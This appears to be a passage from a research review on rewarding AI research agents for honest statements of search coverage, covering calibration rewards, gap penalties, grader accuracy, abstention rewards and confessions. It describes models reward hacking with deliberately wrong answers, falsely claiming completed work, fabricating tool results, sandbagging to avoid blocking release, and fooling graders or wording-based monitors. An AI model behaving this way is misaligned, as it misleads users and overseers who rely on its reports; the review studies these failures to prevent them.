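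A badly chosen reward can even make it profitable to fail. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained three small models on mathematics problems and on questions that came with source texts, so none of them had to search. When the squared-error penalty was twice as large, an honest agent could expect

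p − 2p(1 − p),

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On a hard question, the agent does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose with a confidence of zero, which costs nothing.

Qwen2.5-3B seems to have learned that it could earn reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence. When the researchers rewarded calibration as well as correct answers, its accuracy was lower than when they rewarded correct answers alone. On questions with some sources removed, it fell from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones, and on one of the mathematics sets it fell to almost zero. When they rewarded only calibration, accuracy was close to zero on every dataset. Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that some models gave answers such as "Unknown" with a confidence of zero.

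Tan and colleagues prove that a model can never increase its reward by failing deliberately under the single-strength penalty, the same squared-error reward that Xuan and colleagues tried. In Tan and colleagues' experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy stayed close to the baseline, whereas Xuan and colleagues saw it drop sharply. Such a drop is compatible with the proof, since a reward can give no advantage to deliberate failure and still increase very little when the model improves. The difference between the experiments may also come from the tasks, because only Xuan and colleagues' models had to find their own evidence.

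Tan and colleagues also designed proper rules that penalize overstatement and understatement unequally. A model still scores best by reporting its true confidence, but a rule can penalize overstating it by 20 points more than understating it by 20, or the reverse. In most of their tests, models trained on these rules leaned toward the error with the smaller penalty. For coverage statements, a developer would probably want the larger penalty on overstatement. A doctor who reads 80% when the true figure is 60% may stop looking, while one who reads 40% will only search for longer than necessary.

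### From confidence to recall

An agent that has read 24 of 40 studies may still reach the right conclusion, so its confidence in an answer can differ widely from an estimate of its recall. None of the training described above would teach it to estimate how many studies it missed.

Some newer projects come closer to rewarding accurate statements of coverage. *DualStake* (2026) trains research agents to give separate confidence figures for their evidence and their answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) looks at whether an agent will eventually succeed at a long task, and notes that earlier work on training calibration covered only single answers. But an agent can have enough evidence to support its answer, or meet a task's success criteria, and still have missed much of the relevant literature.

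Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, train a model to judge its own search. After answering a question, the model reviews the record of its search in a fresh context, lists what the question requires and declares the search complete or incomplete. If it is incomplete, the model goes back and continues. The reward for this step depends on the answers before and after it:

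- 1 if the later answer is right, whether or not the earlier one was;
- −0.1 if both are wrong;
- −2 if a right answer becomes wrong.

A separate penalty discourages the model from repeatedly reviewing its search. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 0.429 across ten benchmarks, compared with 0.345 for the strongest rival method. It also found more of the relevant documents as training went on.

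The method improves searching but doesn't directly train the model to report its coverage accurately. The reward doesn't depend on whether the verdict "complete" matches the share of the evidence the model found, so a model that guesses the right answer from little evidence can call its search complete without losing reward. The finished agent also runs without the self-assessment step, so the user never sees the verdict.

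There seems to be no published experiment that rewards an agent for stating its recall accurately, though researchers already have most of what they need to run one. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) gives agents a fixed collection of documents in which people have marked the evidence for each question. It measures how much of that evidence an agent retrieves and how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy. OpenAI's o3, using a basic keyword search, retrieved 57% of the evidence and had a calibration error of about 13%. Researchers could also use the benchmark to ask agents what share of the evidence they think they found, and score their estimates.

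The closest existing work is SeekerGym, where Kim and colleagues asked models to estimate what share of an article's passages they had seen. They corrected these estimates using conformal prediction rather than training the models to estimate better. They compared each model's estimates with the true shares on one set of cases, found the margin of error that held for about 90% of them, and added that margin to both sides of every new estimate.

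The resulting ranges contained the truth 90% of the time, as intended, but they were very wide. The best model, GPT-oss-120b, had a margin of 38 percentage points on Wikipedia articles, which turns an estimate of 60% into a range of 22% to 98%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a margin of 74 points, which turns the same estimate into a range of 0% to 100%.

Kim and colleagues propose that an agent should stop when the bottom of its estimated coverage range reaches a level chosen by the user. With a margin of 38 points, even an agent that thinks it has found everything can guarantee only 62%, so it would never reach a target of 90%. Wide ranges are still better than a false claim of completeness, but an agent needs much better estimates before such a guarantee becomes useful.

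### Known totals and the open web

A grader needs the total number of relevant items to score an agent's stated recall. This limits training to tasks where the total is known, such as fixed document collections, articles split into passages, and questions with verified lists of answers, like those Gupta and colleagues wrote for DeepSearchQA. An agent could learn to estimate its recall on these tasks and still misjudge it on the open web.

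Recall varies too much between subjects for an agent to rely on a typical figure. In SeekerGym, the six models retrieved between 40% and 68% of the passages in articles about cars, but only 10% to 19% in articles on biomedical subjects. The subject and structure of an article affected recall more than the choice of model did. An agent trained mainly on articles about cars might learn to state 60% and usually be right. If it still stated 60% for biomedical subjects, it would overstate its recall by more than 40 percentage points.

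Some evidence suggests that training on confidence carries over to a new setting. When Xuan and colleagues connected their models to a live web search service, those trained with the margin-separated reward were better calibrated than the baseline, and their accuracy was within one point of the baseline's. However, the questions still had short, checkable answers, and only the search tool had changed.

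In the same test, calibration also depended heavily on the setting. Without retraining, the baseline version of Qwen2.5-3B had a calibration error of 0.610 with the Wikipedia search engine and 0.213 with live web search. Live web search raised its accuracy from 35% to 76%, so its high confidence was more often justified. Moving an agent to a harder setting could turn good estimates into overstatements.

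The totals used in training can also be wrong. Random errors do little harm, because if the grader's figure for recall is right on average, the agent still does best by stating the recall it expects. Errors that are consistently in one direction are more serious. Suppose the developer's list for the doctor's question contains only 30 of the 40 eligible studies, including all 24 that the agent found. The grader would calculate the agent's recall as 80%, and the squared-error rule would then train it to state 80% when the true figure is 60%.

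The totals used in training are likely to be too low, because the people who compile lists of relevant studies tend to miss the same obscure studies that agents miss. Estimates from overlapping searches are too low for the same reason. A developer could measure the bias by paying specialist librarians to search exhaustively on a few dozen real questions, then comparing their totals with the ones used in training. The librarians would miss some studies too, but a comparison on open-web questions would at least show whether an agent that states 60% coverage has found closer to 60% or 30% of the studies.

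## Can penalties for unstated gaps deter false completeness?

A grader can check a statement about a known gap using only the agent's transcript. A developer could therefore penalise the doctor's agent for hiding that it never opened 30 records, even if nobody knows how many eligible studies there are.

### Comparing the report with the transcript

To check a report, the grader first lists what the request required, which in the doctor's case was to open all 150 records the searches returned. It then picks out what the report claims about scope, such as "I read all 150 records". Next, it goes through the transcript and counts the records whose contents reached the agent, which gives 120. A filename or a command by itself should not count, and the program that Smyth and colleagues used gives no credit for either. Finally, the grader subtracts a penalty if there is a gap that the report doesn't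 state.

Under this rule, an agent loses marks for overclaiming its coverage or leaving a gap unstated, but not for admitting the gap. *MCAIR* (2026), which studies false reports of completion, similarly counts a run as faithful if the agent departed from the task but clearly said so.

The check covers only records that were returned or opened, so it cannot find the ten studies that no search returned. An agent with a recall of 10% would pass as easily as one with 95%. *LLM Agents for Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a British case in which an agent had to trace who controlled a company. Every chain of ownership ended in a named shareholder, which satisfied the agent's stopping rule, but a separate filing stated that one person with significant control had not been identified. A grader that checked only the chains would have found nothing to penalise.

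### How accurate the check has to be

In the earlier model, a false claim of completeness earns a bonus B, and the grader catches it with probability d and subtracts L. Real checks also make the opposite mistake. Suppose the grader wrongly accuses an agent that did read everything with probability f. Compared with admitting a gap, a false claim then changes the expected score by B − dL and a true claim changes it by B − fL. The penalty works as intended if the first is negative and the second positive, which requires

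f < B/L < d.

With a bonus of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.5, B/L is 0.2. A check that catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones makes a false claim worth −0.2 and a true one worth 0.075. If the same check wrongly flagged 30% of true claims, a true claim would be worth −0.05. An agent that had read all 150 records would do better by saying it had skipped some, and the doctor would waste an afternoon on records the agent had already read.

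Honest agents lose part of their reason to finish well before f reaches 20%. In the earlier example, opening the last 30 records lowered the agent's score by 0.03. If those records add nothing else to the score, finishing and saying so is worth 0.1 − 0.5f − 0.03. This is negative once f passes 14%. Between 14% and 20%, an agent that has already finished will still say so, but one with 30 records left does better to stop and report the gap.

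The developer can also adjust L. For any check with d greater than f, any penalty between B/d and B/f works. With d at 60% and f at 5%, that range is about 0.17 to 2. A wide range is useful because nobody knows B exactly, and B probably varies between graders.

Some experimental evidence suggests that training follows this kind of arithmetic. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether programs had bugs. The answer "correct" always earned b, because the grader did not check it. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input on which the program failed, which it managed with probability p. The expected reward for "buggy" was therefore pr, so the model should learn to bluff by answering "correct" when b is greater than pr. They tested this in seven set-ups, which also included logic puzzles and school mathematics. The model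 never ended up giving mostly the unchecked answer in runs where pr was above b, but it did in most runs where pr was well below b.

Rewarding the honest answer too heavily backfired. Before training, the two code models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. When pr was three times b, these figures fell to 45% and 52%, because the models had learned to report bugs that weren't there. An agent trained with too high an f, or too generous a reward for admissions, might likewise report gaps that don't exist. None of these models had to describe its own coverage, but the experiment shows how changing the incentives affected honesty, which comparisons of finished models cannot show.

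### Tools for auditing claims

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a program that runs alongside a coding agent and lets a reviewer trace each claim to its evidence. Ordinary code first copies the session log and sorts it into messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups these records into steps and phases and connects them with labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reviewer starts from a claim in the report and follows the links to the files and commands behind it.

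In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and reported one passing test run in its final status. The graph separated the tests of the function's main behaviour from a later test of how it handled missing nodes, so the reviewer could see how much the claim covered. Kim, Miao and Liu give no figures for accuracy or cost, and they warn that the model's groupings and links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A penalty for hidden gaps could avoid most of that risk, because the grader can check the log to see whether an agent opened a given record, without using the links.

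Even the log can be incomplete. Smyth and colleagues had to collect the subagents' records and add them to the transcript before counting, because each command-line tool stores them differently. A grader that skipped this step would accuse a lead agent of skipping reading that its subagents had done, which would raise f.

The best published accuracy comes from coding. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Their detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, lists the checkable claims in a report and compares each with the record of the work. On 419 of the reports, its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports) was 93.06%. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given a one-line request to find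 unfaithful claims. If the detector makes both kinds of error equally often, its d is about 93%, well above 20%, and its f is about 7%, well below 20%. The score covers every kind of claim about the work, so the detector's accuracy on scope alone could differ.

Cheaper monitors look only for signs of a false report. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared language-model judges with a simple detector trained on the wording of customer-service agents that falsely claimed success. The detector takes about a millisecond per run and a judge about four seconds. The published recall and precision imply these values of d and f:

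| Share of runs flagged | Wording detector, d | Wording detector, f | Best judge, d | Best judge, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 16% |

With B/L at 0.2, the detector meets the condition at all three settings, while the judge meets it only at the last, and narrowly. Advani says the detector finds four to eight times as many false successes as the judge for the same amount of human review, but that comparison seems unfair to the judge. The figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the detector's test and about 45% in the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would have caught only about 22% of the false successes. The judge still looks much worse than the detector at similar values of f.

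The detector would still be a poor basis for a penalty, because it never checks whether the claim is true. It became much less accurate when Advani moved it between airline and retail tasks. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both detectors and judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. An agent penalised by such a detector could learn to change its wording and keep skipping records. Advani recommends using the detector to choose which runs a person should review.

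### What the grader sees and where the penalty falls

Letting a grader inspect more of a run does not necessarily make the reward more fine-grained. *VeriGraph* (2026), which trains agents to analyse data, gives its judge the agent's answer and a graph of the evidence behind it, but the judge returns a single score. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, uses a verifier to decide whether the agent solved the task and a separate annotator to penalise the specific message that contains an error.

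What the grader can see matters more for deterring false claims. A grader that sees only the report has a d close to zero, however finely it scores. Grading from a summary of the run is not much safer. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a logged summary can differ from what ran, so a reward based on it can credit work the agent never did.

Penalizing only the false claim avoids discouraging the rest of the agent's work. The earlier run scored 0.80 against an average of 0.70. If the grader catches its false claim and subtracts 0.5 from a single score for the run, every action gets a factor of −0.40, including the good queries and the 24 accurate summaries. If the penalty applies only to the false sentence, the other actions keep their factor of 0.10. With a single score, the grader therefore discourages a whole run of good work each time it wrongly flags a claim.

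When a report doesn't mention a gap in its coverage, the grader has no false sentence to penalise and must decide whether the omission amounted to a claim of completeness. That decision is partly a matter of interpretation. A developer can avoid it by requiring every report to state what the agent did not cover.

### A required field for failures

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested a requirement of this kind. They asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. Their main results cover 688 such requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They call a response dishonest if it presents a value the tool did not supply, or if it declines to answer and gives a false reason.

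The rate of dishonesty depended on the model's instructions. It was 10.17% under a neutral prompt and 14.10% under one that told the model to rely on the tool's result. It was 24.67% under the prompt that ships with CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, though the team measured this rate with a slightly different procedure. The kind of failure mattered even more. Under the prompt that told the model to rely on the tool's result, the model was never dishonest when the tool returned an error message, but it was dishonest 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success with the value blacked out.

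That contrast supports the earlier suggestion that agents report errors more reliably than they notice gaps, because a skipped record is more like the blacked-out value than the failed call.

The researchers then added an instruction to write a status line, either "OK" or "FAILED", before each answer. Dishonest responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, a sixteenfold drop. Instructions to verify the tool's result without naming a failure state cut the rate only to between 4.5% and 6.5%. The status line helped less when the team added it to prompts from existing frameworks:

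- CrewAI: from 28.29% to 6.09%, on half of the subject areas
- LlamaIndex: from 13.41% to 3.56%
- smolagents: from 12.06% to 5.81%

Sethi and colleagues attribute the improvement to naming a state that the model may report instead of answering. This is plausible, but the instruction also listed most of the failure types in the test, which may account for part of the effect. The tool also failed in every trial, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfectly honest. The experiment therefore does not measure anything like f.

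The equivalent in a research report would be a line such as "Records returned but not opened: 30". A simple program can detect whether the doctor's agent left the line out, and if the agent writes zero, the grader can compare that with the transcript. Making omissions checkable in this way should raise d for them and lower f. In the tool tests, leaving out the status line was a warning sign, since 46–49% of the responses without one contained a fabrication.

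However, the status line is an instruction, not a training penalty. The team trained no models, so the effect lasts only as long as someone includes the instruction. They suggest that developers could use the status line as a training target and have the software turn silent failures into explicit ones. A research tool could do the latter by counting unopened records and showing the agent the total before it writes its report.

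### Wilful ignorance

A penalty for hiding known gaps could teach an agent to avoid learning about them. Suppose the doctor's agent runs fewer searches, gets 100 records, opens them all and finds 20 eligible studies. It can truthfully say it read every record its searches returned, so it collects the bonus for completeness without risking the penalty. But its recall has fallen from 60% to 50%, and the gap, which the doctor could have seen before, is now invisible to everyone.

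This objection is serious because the penalty leaves the bonus for claiming completeness in place and only stops agents from earning it with a false claim. One reply is to set the requirements before the agent starts, for example by naming the databases and search terms, so that a narrow search counts as a gap. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a search method that keeps a list of what a question requires and names the items still open. Someone other than the agent should control that list. *Bounded Loops* (2026) applies this principle to software tasks, where a check the agent cannot alter decides whether the work is complete. It adds that developers must still measure how often the check accepts unfinished work, which is 1 − d in the model.

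Developers can also make it worthwhile for agents to find gaps. On tasks with a known total, rewarding recall would favour wider searches. On other tasks, the grader could give a claim of completeness the same marks as an accurate admission of gaps, which brings B close to zero. Neither measure fully protects an open-ended search, where the person who sets the requirements may not know which databases matter. Whether agents trained with a penalty for unstated gaps would search less is untested.

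### Selective reading and the cost of checking

Skipping files is often sensible. A good researcher rules out many records by their titles, and an agent that had to open every one would waste time and money. The penalty applies only to gaps the report doesn't state, so an agent that writes "I screened the titles and opened 120 of the 150 records" isn't penalized. Smyth and colleagues' lenient rule protects agents further by accepting a single line from each file. But it would make a weak training target, because an agent could satisfy it by printing the first few lines of every file in a folder.

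Reading whole transcripts takes a lot of work when the grader has to judge the quality of the research. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that a judge given one open-ended request to criticise a long run tends to focus on whatever stands out near the end. The paper's own judge has to cite line numbers and rerun suspicious calculations. *Thomson* (2026), which describes rewards for training on research reports, found that checking claims against evidence can take a lot of computing power and slow training.

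Counting opened records takes much less work, because a program can do it and the judge then needs only the report and the resulting list. Protecting the log also takes little computation. The prototype of *Soei* (2026), a logging system for coding agents, can verify about 126,000 events per second. Verification confirms only that nobody has altered the log, so someone still has to compare it with the report.

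The developer could also check only some of the runs. If it audits a random share a of them, the condition becomes

a × f < B/L < a × d.

With d at 93% and B/L at 0.2, deterrence would require auditing about 22% of runs. Raising L from 0.5 to 2 would reduce this to about 5%, but rare, heavy penalties make training less stable, and each wrong accusation does more damage. Unchecked claims also create extra work. When users in Yang and colleagues' sample challenged a false report, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of agent time.

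### What happened when OpenAI rewarded admissions

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains research agents with a penalty for unstated gaps in coverage. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card describes related training, in which the company gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary hardware or browsing with a broken tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

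The model was deceptive much less often than its predecessor, o3. The rate fell from 47% to 17% on coding tasks, from 61% to 11% with broken browsing tools, and from 87% to 9% on questions about missing images. In a sample representative of real conversations, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning flagged 2.1% of responses, down from 4.8%. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this training.

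The improvement may not extend to skipped files. As Smyth and colleagues point out, the GPT-5.6 models came out after this training, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading. The training may still have helped somewhat, since nobody has tested the same models without it. But it taught models to admit when a task was impossible, and the reviews in OverclaimBench could be completed.

Briefly's news digest *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat* describes a method closer to a required field. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a "confession" listing the instructions it received and whether it met them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, so admitting a shortcut raises the reward and leaves the main answer's score unchanged. A research agent trained this way could disclose the 30 unopened records without losing marks for comprehensiveness.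 The user would benefit only if the product displayed the confession with the report.

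## Can agents be rewarded for reporting searches that found nothing?

A penalty for unstated gaps gives an agent no reason to report a search that found nothing. A doctor who wants to know whether anyone has tested a treatment in children needs to hear about such a search, because "I found nothing" and "I didn't look" call for different next steps. Developers could reward agents for reporting these searches, but the reward would have to depend on how good each search was. The closest existing methods train a model to admit that it has no answer or that it took a shortcut, but not to describe where it looked.

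### What to report about an empty search

"I found no trials in children" doesn't tell the doctor how hard the agent looked. A more useful report might read:

> "On 1 October I searched PubMed for the treatment's name together with the phrase 'paediatric trial', limited to papers published in English since 2010. The search returned 64 records. I read the titles and abstracts of the first 40, and none described a trial in children."

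The doctor can now see how the agent could have missed a trial. The trial's paper might describe its patients only as "adolescents", date from 2005, appear in another database or be among the 24 records the agent didn't screen.

Medical reviewers already report their searches in detail. PRISMA-S, a 2021 checklist, has 16 items on reporting literature searches. Reviewers who follow it name each database, copy out each search exactly as they ran it, state any limits such as language, give the date of the last search and record how many results each source returned. The main PRISMA guideline adds a diagram of how many records they screened and excluded. A program could fill in most of these details from an agent's transcript, leaving the agent to explain what it screened and why it stopped.

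### How much an empty search is worth

The earlier calculation about trials in children, which started from even odds, works for any search. Let s be the search's power, meaning the chance that it would find such a trial if there were one. After an empty search,

new odds = old odds × (1 − s).

If the search had 80% power, finding nothing lowers the odds that a trial exists from 1 to 0.2, and the probability from 50% to about 17%. If it had only 20% power, the odds fall to 0.8 and the probability to about 44%. The doctor could reasonably stop after the search with 80% power but would learn very little from the one with 20%.

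Real searches can be as weak as the second one. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) ran search agents over 21 million Wikipedia passages and added paraphrased copies of a false claim. On questions that the small model Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly before any copies were added, it retrieved the passage containing the true answer in 53% of runs with one copy and 20% with eight, because the copies filled the top results and the model stopped searching early. If an agent in that position reported finding nothing to contradict the claim, a reader should hardly become more confident in the claim.

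Rewarding each empty search would therefore be a mistake. Seven or eight independent searches with a power of 20% lower the odds about as much as one search with a power of 80%, but they would earn the agent seven or eight times the reward. In practice the weak searches would lower the odds even less, because they would overlap.

One alternative is a reward proportional to −log(1 − s), which gives the 80% search about seven times as much as the 20% search. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so an agent would gain nothing by splitting one good search into several weaker ones, as long as the developer measured each search by what it added to the earlier ones.

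The developer would also need to know s, which nobody knows for the open web. A developer could measure it in training by picking a question whose answer lies in a known document, hiding the document and letting the agent search. Rerunning the agent's queries with the document restored then shows whether they would have returned it. An agent could earn credit this way for a thorough search that found nothing. Nobody seems to have published a reward of this kind.

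### How outcome rewards discourage "I don't know"

Published training methods reward abstaining from an answer when the evidence is missing, which is simpler than reporting a search that found nothing. An ordinary outcome reward discourages abstaining because only a guess has a chance of earning credit.

Yang and colleagues gave a search agent, Qwen2.5-7B, questions from which they had deleted the evidence, and allowed it to abstain. Before training, it abstained on 47% of them. They then used a standard recipe to train it to answer questions correctly. Within 100 training steps, it abstained on between 3% and 14% in three runs.

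The researchers compared the same model before and after training, so their results are fairly direct evidence about incentives, though they concern short answers rather than claims about coverage. The training also seems to have removed a general willingness to abstain more than any skill at judging when to abstain. Every model they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present.

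### Paying more for abstaining on hard questions

One remedy is to score an abstention between a wrong answer and a right one, but a fixed score can teach a model to abstain far too often. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B from scratch with a reward of 0.05 for abstaining and 1 for a correct answer. The model learned to abstain on 99.9% of questions.

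Their own method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning, makes the payment depend on the question. They first measure how often an ordinary search agent gets each training question right. If it succeeds with probability p, the payment for abstaining starts at

1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the agent should prefer to answer. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.45 on a question that the original agent got right 5% of the time, but only 0.02 on one it got right 90% of the time. By this formula, abstaining pays on average when p is below about 25%. The method then lowers the payment if the model starts abstaining more than expected and raises it if the model abstains too little.

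The table shows averages over three benchmarks whose questions require several searches. All four versions first learned to search by imitating a stronger model. The wrong-answer column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
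| Scaled to difficulty (γ = 0.2) | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Compared with no reward for abstaining, the scaled reward removed about 16 wrong answers and two correct ones per hundred questions. The fixed reward of 0.2 removed about as many wrong answers but more than six correct ones. If a wrong answer does much more harm than a missing one, a doctor might prefer the version with a fixed reward of 0.8, which was wrong least often. Zhang and colleagues picked γ = 0.2 after comparing six values, apparently on the same benchmarks, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

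They point out that models tend to do worse on subjects connected with minority cultures or less common languages, so a payment based on past success could teach an agent to give up sooner on those subjects. A user might then take "not enough information" as a sign that little evidence exists, when the agent had learned to give up early.

### Training on questions with the evidence removed

EchoSpec, the training method that Yang and colleagues developed, ties the reward for abstaining to whether an answer was there to find. The researchers take a question with a known source and create altered versions of the document collection. In some they add copies of a true or false claim, in others they rewrite the source, and in others they delete it along with any related passage that gives the answer. They therefore know the right response in every version. The main reward, with the values they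 used, is:

| What the agent does | Evidence present | Evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly after retrieving the source | 1 | – |
| Answers correctly without retrieving the source | 0.25 | – |
| Abstains | 0 | 1 |
| Gives any other answer | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Suppose the agent has retrieved the source and has probability p of answering correctly. Answering earns p − 0.1(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better if p is above 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 would raise it to 50% and a penalty of 4 to 80%.

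That threshold assumes the answer exists, but an agent that has found nothing can't know this. Under the published settings, about one training run in eight had its evidence deleted. After an empty search with a power of 80%, the chance that the evidence is missing rises from 12.5% to about 42%, so abstaining earns 0.42 on average. Answering without the source earns at most 0.25, so abstaining is better. After an empty search with a power of 20%, abstaining earns only 0.15 on average, and an agent should answer if it is more than about 72% sure. So in principle this reward depends on how well the agent searched, even though nobody measures each search's power.

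The agent also gets a bonus for retrieving the source and the articles that lead to it. Because the bonus depends only on what the agent retrieved, it encourages further searching without favoring either answering or abstaining.

EchoSpec training improved answers more consistently than abstentions. Averaged over seven standard question sets, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that were correct rose from 41.1% to 47.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, it rose from 28.4% to 55.4%. With the evidence deleted, Llama abstained on 52.5% of questions, up from 5.0% before training. Qwen abstained on 37.6%, far more than under the ordinary outcome reward but less than the 49.2% before any training.

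An abstention is useful to a reader only if the agent abstains more often when the evidence is really missing. With the evidence in place, the trained Qwen model still abstained on 27.8% of questions and the Llama model on 25.0%. If a reader starts with even odds that the evidence is missing, an abstention raises the probability to

0.376 / (0.376 + 0.278) ≈ 57%

for Qwen and to about 68% for Llama. Both models have become more careful, but "I couldn't find it" is still weak evidence that it isn't there.

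Yang and colleagues also tested the search agent that Zhang and colleagues had released, and it never explicitly declined to answer when the evidence was missing. In about 60% of these runs, it tried to search again after using up its four searches. The same agent abstained on about 1% or less of ordinary questions in their tests, compared with 19.2% in its developers' own results at γ = 0.2. A difference in set-up probably explains part of that gap, so the missing-evidence result may overstate how badly the agent generalises.

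Both methods teach an agent to decide whether to answer, but not to describe its search. In one example, the agent trained with EchoSpec looked for the childhood nickname of the American football player Colin Kaepernick, which the researchers had removed from the collection. It ran three sensible queries, found nothing and returned only the word "ABSTAIN", although a user would have learned more from a list of the queries.

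### Why agents learn to abstain too often

An agent that gets some reward for giving up may stop trying. Zhang and colleagues think this happens mainly because refusing takes one step, while a successful search takes many. A detail of the training algorithm can make the problem much worse.

Many methods subtract the average score for a question from each run's score, then divide the result by the standard deviation of the scores for that question. Suppose an agent attempts a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers that score −0.1 each and abstaining twice for a score of zero. The average is −0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so each abstention gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. A penalty of 10 would give identical results because the size of the penalty cancels out, so the developer can no longer use it to control how cautious the agent becomes.

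With division by the standard deviation and a penalty of only 0.1, EchoSpec agents were abstaining on 61–79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Yang and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average without dividing.

The same arithmetic may explain the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw with a reward of 0.05. If six attempts score zero and two abstentions score 0.05, the abstentions again get +1.73, just as they would with a reward of 0.5. A developer who adds a small reward for reporting empty searches could likewise train an agent to favor finding nothing.

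### A second output scored only for honesty

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to write confessions whose scores don't affect the main answer's score, so candour doesn't compete with the rest of the report. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), each confession lists everything the answer should have achieved, assesses whether the answer did so, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

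For the doctor's agent, one item on the list might be "Find any trials in children". The agent could report that it ran three queries, screened 40 of 64 records and found none.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect a model to confess truthfully. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it gets more reward on average by cheating. In its confession, it could try to fool the grader again, or it could point to where it cheated, which is easy for a grader to check. Admitting the cheating gets more reward on average as long as the grader accepts true admissions more than half the time.

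OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not contain 12 words. As training went on, the grader judged the answers less accurately. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted almost every failure.

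The argument works well for gaps the agent knows about, because a grader can easily verify an admission that the agent left 30 records unopened. It works less well when the agent confesses that nothing went wrong, because the grader then has to look for a failure itself, which is as hard as grading the original work. The agent also can't confess to gaps it doesn't know about.

### How often confessions miss something

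OpenAI designed tasks to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour, and tested the model on them. These tasks were unlike those in the model's confession training. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases.

The 4.4% average is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If the model broke an instruction in half of all cases, it would have failed to confess in about 9% of those. If it broke one in a tenth of all cases, it would have failed to confess in 44% of those. The average therefore doesn't show how far to trust a confession that reports no problems.

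Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions were already mostly right. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. An exception was a test in which the model had a reason to give wrong answers on purpose, because a high score would have stopped its release. After training, it more often admitted to the wrong answers without explaining why it had given them.

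These gains may not come from greater honesty. Training can correct dishonesty only if it is already there, and GPT-5 confessed fairly well before any special training. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to real confusion, and a check of the model from before the training also found no deliberate omissions. The training may instead have taught the model to examine its work more thoroughly.

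Studies that start with a dishonest model give clearer evidence. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses short dialogues in which a model answers a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then says whether it told the truth. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that models trained on such dialogues also became more likely to admit hidden objectives. In similar work at Anthropic, training on honest self-reports raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests, three of which used models that researchers had trained to lie.

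The Anthropic team also tried giving the model a separate channel reserved for honest statements, an idea similar to confessions. No version did better than general honesty training, and models told the same lies in the honest channel as elsewhere. OpenAI's word-counting experiment is more encouraging, since its model learned to mislead one grader but still confessed to another. But the researchers did not repeat that experiment without confession training, so the model might have admitted its failures anyway.

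Whether an agent is dishonest or mistaken matters less for coverage statements than for research on deception. An agent that has lost track of what it read needs to check its transcript, and training it to check more carefully would help the user even if it was never dishonest.

### Confessions that users never see

A confession doesn't help a doctor who reads only the report, and training an agent to confess doesn't remove its reason for making a false claim. According to Barak and colleagues, an AI that cheats keeps its reward for the main task and gets a second one for admitting that it cheated, so B − dL in the earlier model stays the same.

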